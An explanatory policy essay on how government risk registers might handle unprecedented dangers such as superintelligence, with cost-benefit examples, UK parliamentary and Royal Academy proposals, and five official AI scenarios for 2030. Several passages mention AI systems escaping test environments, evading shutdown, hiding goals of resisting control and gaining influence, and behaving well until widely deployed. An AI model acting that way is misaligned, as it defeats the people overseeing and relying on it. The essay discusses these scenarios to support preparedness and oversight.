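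If a catalogue lists only hazards that have already occurred, it will exclude aliens, but also superintelligence, and in 1944 it would have excluded nuclear weapons. Whether it includes supervolcanoes depends on what counts as a record. No one has written an eyewitness account of an eruption that large, so an editor who accepted only written history would leave them out, even though geologists have repeatedly dated such eruptions.

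The pathway rule can let in far too many risks. It would allow an alien attack, because no law of physics clearly forbids aliens from learning that the Earth exists, travelling here and attacking. A stricter version would also require that the first steps are already under way or have happened on a small scale. Superintelligence passes this test, because companies are trying to build it and AI agents have already broken out of test environments. An alien attack fails it, since astronomers have not found any aliens. Nanotechnology is borderline. Living cells show that molecular machinery can copy itself, but nobody has built an artificial version that could do what the worst scenarios require.

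A plausible pathway can still be unlikely. *Guidelines for Emerging Risk Governance* (2015), from the International Risk Governance Council (IRGC), a body in Lausanne that advises governments and companies, illustrates this with a five-step story. If each step has an 80% chance, the whole story has only a 33% chance. Requiring a plausible pathway also excludes dangers whose mechanism nobody knows, such as the "unknown consequences" on the Global Challenges Foundation's 2015 list.

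A minimum probability is less objective than it looks, because whether a risk meets it depends on choices that have little to do with the danger. The chance of a supervolcanic eruption is about 0.2% in 30 years, so it fails a 1% threshold, but it passes if the editor counts over 150 years. For superintelligence, the result depends on whose estimate the editor uses. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was above 1% and the superforecasters' was below it.

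Lowering the threshold creates a different problem. Suppose an editor lowers it to 0.2% to include the supervolcano, then asks 100 people to estimate the risk from hostile aliens. If 99 of them answer zero and one answers 20%, the average is 0.2%, which is enough to list hostile aliens too.

If severity were the only criterion, a catalogue would include all four cases and any other catastrophe someone could imagine. It could also exclude useful entries, such as AI agents disrupting hospitals for a week. That would not be a global catastrophe, but planners could learn more from preparing for it than from a vague entry about the end of civilisation.

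The strict pathway rule works best when risks are first filtered by severity. Under this test, the supervolcano and superintelligence qualify, the aliens do not, and nanotechnology is a judgement call. Probability is more useful later, for deciding how much to spend on a listed risk.

### The case against listing early

Every entry takes up officials' time, and registers already tend to grow. The House of Lords' *Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2021), a committee report on UK risk planning after Covid-19 arrived, records this complaint from several witnesses. Lord Ricketts, a former national security adviser, said the 2020 public register, which listed 38 risks, was not "much guide to prioritising resources". The academic David Blagden suggested that the list kept growing because officials did not want to be proven wrong. By July 2026 the register had 95 risks, though not all editions divide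 risks in the same way.

Adding superintelligence to a list of 95 risks takes little effort, but it may also achieve little. BCI's *Why Horizon Scanning Matters* (2026), from a professional body for people who keep organisations running during disruptions, reports that just over 40% of organisations use national or industry risk registers to look for new threats. Only 3.4% of the practitioners surveyed named pandemics as a top concern for the next five to ten years, although a pandemic is among the most severe risks in the UK register. These findings are a better reason to shorten the list than to leave superintelligence off it.

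A register entry records a risk without raising an alarm, so it need not cause alarm fatigue, where people stop reacting after repeated false alarms. The UK, for example, has listed dam collapse for years without telling people downstream to evacuate. Fatigue is more likely if ministers bring up superintelligence in every speech, which they can do whether or not the register lists it.

Officials may also fear looking foolish if they list superintelligence and nothing happens for 20 years. Some people might then take the government's flood warnings less seriously. But a government can also lose credibility by understating a risk. In a House of Lords (2023) debate on the committee's report, its chair recalled the official estimate that a coronavirus pandemic might kill up to 100 people in the UK. By then, about 211,000 had died. The danger was on the list, but the estimate was falsely reassuring,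 so a government that lists superintelligence should admit how little anyone knows about it.

The most serious objection is that there may be nothing useful to do. The UN working group made the availability of measures a condition of entry, and it is hard to see what a council could do about a hostile superintelligence. But IRGC describes six possible responses to an emerging risk:

- act on the factors that help it emerge
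- take precautions, including avoiding the activity altogether
- reduce vulnerability
- change how much risk the organisation will accept
- use the methods that already work for familiar risks
- do nothing for now, but keep watching

At least the first three apply to superintelligence. Governments can require tests, delay a dangerous release, and make sure that hospitals can run without AI. An entry would be pointless for a danger that allowed none of these.

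### The case for listing early

The simplest benefit of listing a risk is that one department becomes responsible for it. In a note on emerging risks in the public sector, IRGC (2013) calls this giving the risk a "home". Without one, each department can assume that another is dealing with the problem. But naming a responsible department can also lead the others to assume that they don't need to prepare. One witness told the House of Lords committee that the health department's planning for a pandemic had been flawed, and that some other departments had done almost none. An entry for loss of control over AI should therefore name the departments that have to help, as well as the one in charge.

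Listing also gives planners more time. Training hospital staff to work without AI takes years, and so does negotiating an international agreement. IRGC notes that the chance to intervene in a fast-changing system may be brief, so planners have to prepare their response in advance. However, early plans go out of date. A plan written for the chatbots of early 2023 would be of little use against the agents of 2026. Planners therefore have reason to revise their plans often and to start with the parts that stay relevant longer, such as deciding who has the authority to disconnect a system.

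Exercises can reveal problems that nobody notices in a written plan. In a rehearsal of an AI incident, for example, officials might discover that their only list of emergency contacts is on the network they have just shut down. In February 2016, the UK's Exercise Alice rehearsed an outbreak of MERS, a disease caused by a coronavirus. Its lessons included the need for clarity about quarantine and self-isolation, and for instructions on protective equipment. Later that year, Exercise Cygnus tested the response to pandemic influenza, but the House of Lords committee found that the government had not put the exercise's central lessons into practice before Covid-19. An exercise is worth doing only if someone checks afterwards that departments have fixed the problems it revealed.

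### A break-even example

Preparation can be worth its cost even if it only limits the damage. The following numbers are illustrative. Suppose preparation costs 1 billion dollars, and the catastrophe would cost 10 trillion dollars. Preparation doesn't make it any less likely but reduces the loss by 1%, or 100 billion dollars. The break-even probability is:

cost ÷ (reduction × loss) = 1 billion ÷ (1% × 10 trillion) = 1%

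Preparation pays for itself if the chance of the catastrophe over the period covered is above 1%. Suppose one expert puts the chance at 2% and another at 0.5%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Expected saving | Saving minus cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5 billion dollars | −0.5 billion dollars |
| 1% | 1 billion dollars | 0 |
| 2% | 2 billion dollars | +1 billion dollars |

The experts reach opposite decisions even though both think the catastrophe is very unlikely. Their estimates differ by a factor of four, about half the gap between the two groups in the forecasting tournament. Averaging the estimates doesn't settle whether to prepare. The ordinary average is 1.25%, which favours preparation, but the geometric mean, which many forecasters prefer for combining probabilities, is exactly 1%.

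The break-even probability depends just as much on the other assumptions. If preparation reduced the loss by 0.1% instead of 1%, it would be worth its cost only if the probability of catastrophe were above 10%. If the catastrophe cost 100 billion dollars, the bottom of the "catastrophic" level in the 2026 expert survey, preparation would break even only if the catastrophe were certain. And if the loss came 20 years from now and the government discounted future money at 3% a year, the break-even probability would rise to about 1.8%.

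The minister could also pay for more research before deciding. Suppose the two experts are equally likely to be right, and a $50 million study would show which one is. Preparing immediately has an expected net benefit of $250 million. Waiting for the study and preparing only if it supports the 2% estimate has an expected net benefit of $450 million, because the minister avoids wasting money on preparation if the other expert is right.

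But waiting can make preparation less effective. If the delay halved the reduction in losses, preparation would only break even at 2%, and the government would have spent 50 million dollars on an answer it could no longer use. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that policymakers ask advisers what evidence would change their minds and whether they expect it to arrive in time to act. In this example, the advisers' answer would be more useful than a slightly better estimate of the probability.

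### Expected value, precaution and robust measures

The calculation above uses expected value. IRGC describes a version of this method as the dominant approach when probabilities come from experience or reliable models, or when experts don't dispute them. The method works well for floods, but when experts disagree as much as they do about superintelligence, the "best" choice may be best only under one person's assumptions. IRGC warns that trying to find the best choice in such cases can be futile and even dangerous.

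Precaution gives priority to avoiding the worst outcome. A strict version, maximin, compares only the worst cases. In the example, the worst case is a loss of 10,000 billion dollars without preparation and 9,901 billion dollars with it, including the cost of preparing. Under maximin, preparation is therefore the better choice whether the chance is 2% or one in a trillion, and so would be an equally effective defence against aliens. Precaution can also do harm, since delaying an AI system could delay a medicine it would have helped to find.

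A milder form of precaution keeps decisions reversible. In 2014 the European Medicines Agency began a trial of "adaptive licensing", under which a new drug goes first to a limited group of patients and then to more patients as evidence accumulates. AI companies could release a powerful model in the same way, first to a few organisations and then more widely. This would limit the damage from misuse or ordinary faults but help much less if a model behaved well until it had wide access.

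The third approach looks for what IRGC calls robust measures, which do reasonably well under every forecast. Suppose the 1 billion dollar programme in the example would recover 900 million by reducing the damage from ordinary cyberattacks and power cuts. The risk of an AI catastrophe then has to justify only the remaining 100 million, so the break-even probability falls from 1% to 0.1%. Both experts would now support the programme without changing their estimates.

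Measures that would be useful under a wide range of forecasts are usually the best place to start. The Federation of American Scientists similarly intends its recommendations to hold across competing views of AI's future. But some measures are useful only if the worst forecasts are right. A way to find and delete every copy of an escaped model has few other uses, and a government that funded only robust measures might never develop one. Deciding whether to fund these narrower measures requires a judgement about how likely the worst forecasts are.

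### What the Lords proposed and the government accepted

The House of Lords committee heard from 85 witnesses, including some on AI. At the time, officials assessed each risk over a two-year outlook and plotted it by likelihood and impact. The committee concluded that this method handled unlikely but very severe risks badly. Estimates of likelihood could be uncertain by a factor of ten or more, and a neat position on a chart could create "a false sense of confidence". Patrick Vallance, then the government's chief scientific adviser, told the committee that looking only two years ahead gives "the wrong answer".

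The committee recommended organising the assessment around consequences that many risks share, with a smaller list of risks that have very severe consequences or need special plans. It wanted several scenarios for any risk that could take different forms, and a five-year assessment that officials would update annually. It also wanted a 15-year assessment of unlikely risks and the most significant ones, which would help with a technology that seems manageable over five years but not over fifteen. An independent Office for Preparedness and Resilience, under a Chief Risk Officer, would check whether departments were ready.

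The committee also wanted officials to group risks by the kind of management they need, using six classes devised by the risk researcher Ortwin Renn. Superintelligence fits the "Pandora's box" class, where likelihood and impact are both uncertain and the damage would be widespread and irreversible. Hostile aliens fit the same class, so the classes help officials sort risks already on a list but not decide which ones belong there.

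The Cabinet Office's *Government response to Preparing for Extreme Risks* (2022) agreed with these changes to the assessment "in principle" and accepted many of them. Officials would write more than one scenario for a risk where this reduced uncertainty or where the scenarios would need different responses. They would assess some risks over up to five years, but malicious risks over only two, because the uncertainty beyond that was too great. The government did not commit to the 15-year assessment and left the independent office for further consideration.

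The government rejected a recommendation to make operators of critical infrastructure publish audited continuity plans. The recommendation also proposed that energy companies report near misses to their regulators. The government replied that departments already worked closely with operators and had established ways to report significant incidents. Four years later, the Cabinet Office was proposing ways to report near misses involving AI.

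### Impact and preparedness

In January 2021 the Cabinet Office commissioned a separate review of its risk assessment method from the Royal Academy of Engineering. *Building resilience*, published in 2023, sets out the review's lessons and 13 recommendations. The Academy's most radical idea was to stop using likelihood as the main way of setting priorities, and instead chart each risk by its impact and how prepared the UK is for it.

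Officials would first list the consequences of several scenarios for each risk. They would then assess preparedness separately for consequences it shares with other risks, such as power cuts, and for those specific to it. For an escaped AI agent, the first assessment would cover a hospital's generators, and the second would cover any procedure for finding copies of the agent, which few hospitals have. Risks with a high impact and low preparedness would get attention first. Officials would expect each risk to move across a chart of impact against preparedness as preparations improved, so a risk that stayed in the same place for years would reflect badly on whoever was responsible for it.

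This method suits unprecedented risks because officials don't have to invent a probability. But it would rank an alien attack at the top of the list, since the impact could be enormous and nobody has prepared for it. The Academy limits the method to risks with "a non-zero likelihood", but that doesn't rule out an alien attack. The chart therefore needs a rule for which risks to include, such as the strict pathway test. The Academy also accepts that likelihood matters when a country cannot expand its response quickly. It tried the method on a flooding scenario, which was a useful test of the procedure but an easy one, because the effects of floods are well known.

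The Academy's advice on timing is easier to adopt: review each risk as often as that risk requires, and again after any near miss at home or abroad. Under that rule, officials would have reopened the UK's public analysis of AI as a chronic risk after the Hugging Face attack in July 2026. Otherwise, the analysis may stay unchanged until 2029.

### Five AI scenarios for 2030

The UK government has already tried an alternative to a single worst case for AI. In July 2026 its Government Office for Science published five scenarios for 2030, developed with the science department, the AI Security Institute and outside experts. The office built them around five things that are both important and uncertain: how capable AI becomes, who has access to it, how safe it is, how widely people adopt it, and how countries compete over it. Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to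 stress-test policy* (2026) describes them:

1. In a "slow burn", people use AI widely, but legal, social and safety constraints limit its autonomy. The economy gains little.
2. Countries and companies compete at the frontier. More of them benefit, but malicious use is widespread because attackers generally stay ahead of defenders.
3. By 2030, AI can do most tasks that a remote worker could. People remain involved in most of them, and allied countries agree on safety standards, though it is hard to check who complies.
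4. AI reaches a similar level from 2029, and businesses adopt it much faster. The systems are generally safe but displace a large share of office and other cognitive workers, and most of the profits go abroad.
5. From 2029, the leading systems outperform experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The United States and China race each other and neglect safety. The systems have hidden goals of resisting control and gaining influence, and they have significant control over critical services.

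The office suggests that departments test their plans against all five scenarios. Suppose a health ministry wants to use AI to sort emergency patients at night. The plan works in the slow-burn scenario. In the second, it needs better protection from attackers, and in the fourth, the ministry may depend on one foreign supplier. In the fifth, the plan is dangerous unless staff can still sort patients themselves. Having some staff regularly practise this helps in at least three of the five scenarios, so the ministry can justify it without deciding which scenario is most likely.

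Departments can also use "backcasting", choosing a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that would lead to it. A ministry that preferred the third scenario would work out what inspectors would need by 2029 to check that countries were following the safety standards, and so which negotiations should begin now.

The scenarios are more likely than a single worst case to prevent a repeat of the UK's mistake with influenza. They also include a loss of control in a public, official planning document, which the risk register does not do.

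But the scenarios can't replace a register entry. The government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, describes them as "not predictions", so a minister cannot use them to work out how much to spend. The fifth describes AI systems that could cause severe harm, but it does not describe an emergency, so a hospital could not use the scenario as reported to work out which services would fail first or for how long. All five also end in 2030, so they could all miss a danger that takes longer to develop. Emergency planners would need a more detailed version of the fifth scenario, starting on the day something goes wrong.

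### A separate tier for unprecedented risks

These proposals could be combined in a short, separate list of unprecedented risks. The Lords committee's list of very severe risks comes close to this, as does IRGC's "watch list", from which a risk is either dropped or moved into the portfolio an organisation manages routinely. Each entry would have a named owner, a review date, and written conditions for promotion and removal. The table shows what two entries might look like.

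| | Superintelligence beyond human control | Mature nanotechnology |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Science department | Chief scientific adviser |
| Review | Every six months, and after any serious near miss | Every five years |
| Promote to the main register if | An AI system evades shutdown outside a test, or experts can describe a credible route to disaster within five years | A laboratory builds a machine that can copy itself from simple chemicals |
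| Remove if | Researchers find a reliable way to control such systems, or strong evidence that nobody can build one | Two reviews in a row find no progress towards such a machine |

The supervolcano doesn't need this tier because geologists can estimate how often one erupts, so officials can consider it for the main register like any other hazard. The aliens get no entry in either the tier or the register. Smaller AI incidents, such as agents that escape from a company and disrupt hospitals, belong on the main register because officials can already write a usable scenario for them.

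The nanotechnology entry would take perhaps a few days' work every five years. That is little enough work to justify including a borderline case, and it is a large part of the argument for a separate tier. On the main register, the same entry would need a scenario, a likelihood and an impact score, most of which would be guesswork.

Ownership is harder to get right for AI. The UK's science department knows the most about the subject, but it also promotes the AI industry. IRGC separates the risk owner, who manages the risk, from a "conductor", who brings together experts and decision-makers and checks that the process works. It compares this role to that of a government's chief scientific adviser. This arrangement would let the science department keep managing the risk while someone outside it decided whether the risk had met the conditions for promotion. The independent office that the Lords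 wanted would have been a natural place for that person.

The tier could easily become a place for risks that nobody wants to deal with, and AI's unscored entry among the UK's chronic risks is a warning of this. To avoid it, the owner should have to report to Parliament on each review date, and should run at least one exercise between reviews for any danger that is changing quickly. A limit of about ten entries would also help, because an editor who wanted to add an eleventh would have to argue that it mattered more than one already listed.

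Removing risks from the catalogue is likely to be the weakest part of the process. Ministers won't want to be blamed for deleting a risk shortly before it happens, so entries may stay long after the reasons for them have gone. Automatic expiry would solve this for nanotechnology, where a lack of progress is good evidence that the danger is still far off, but it would be a mistake for superintelligence, where several uneventful years would be much weaker evidence.
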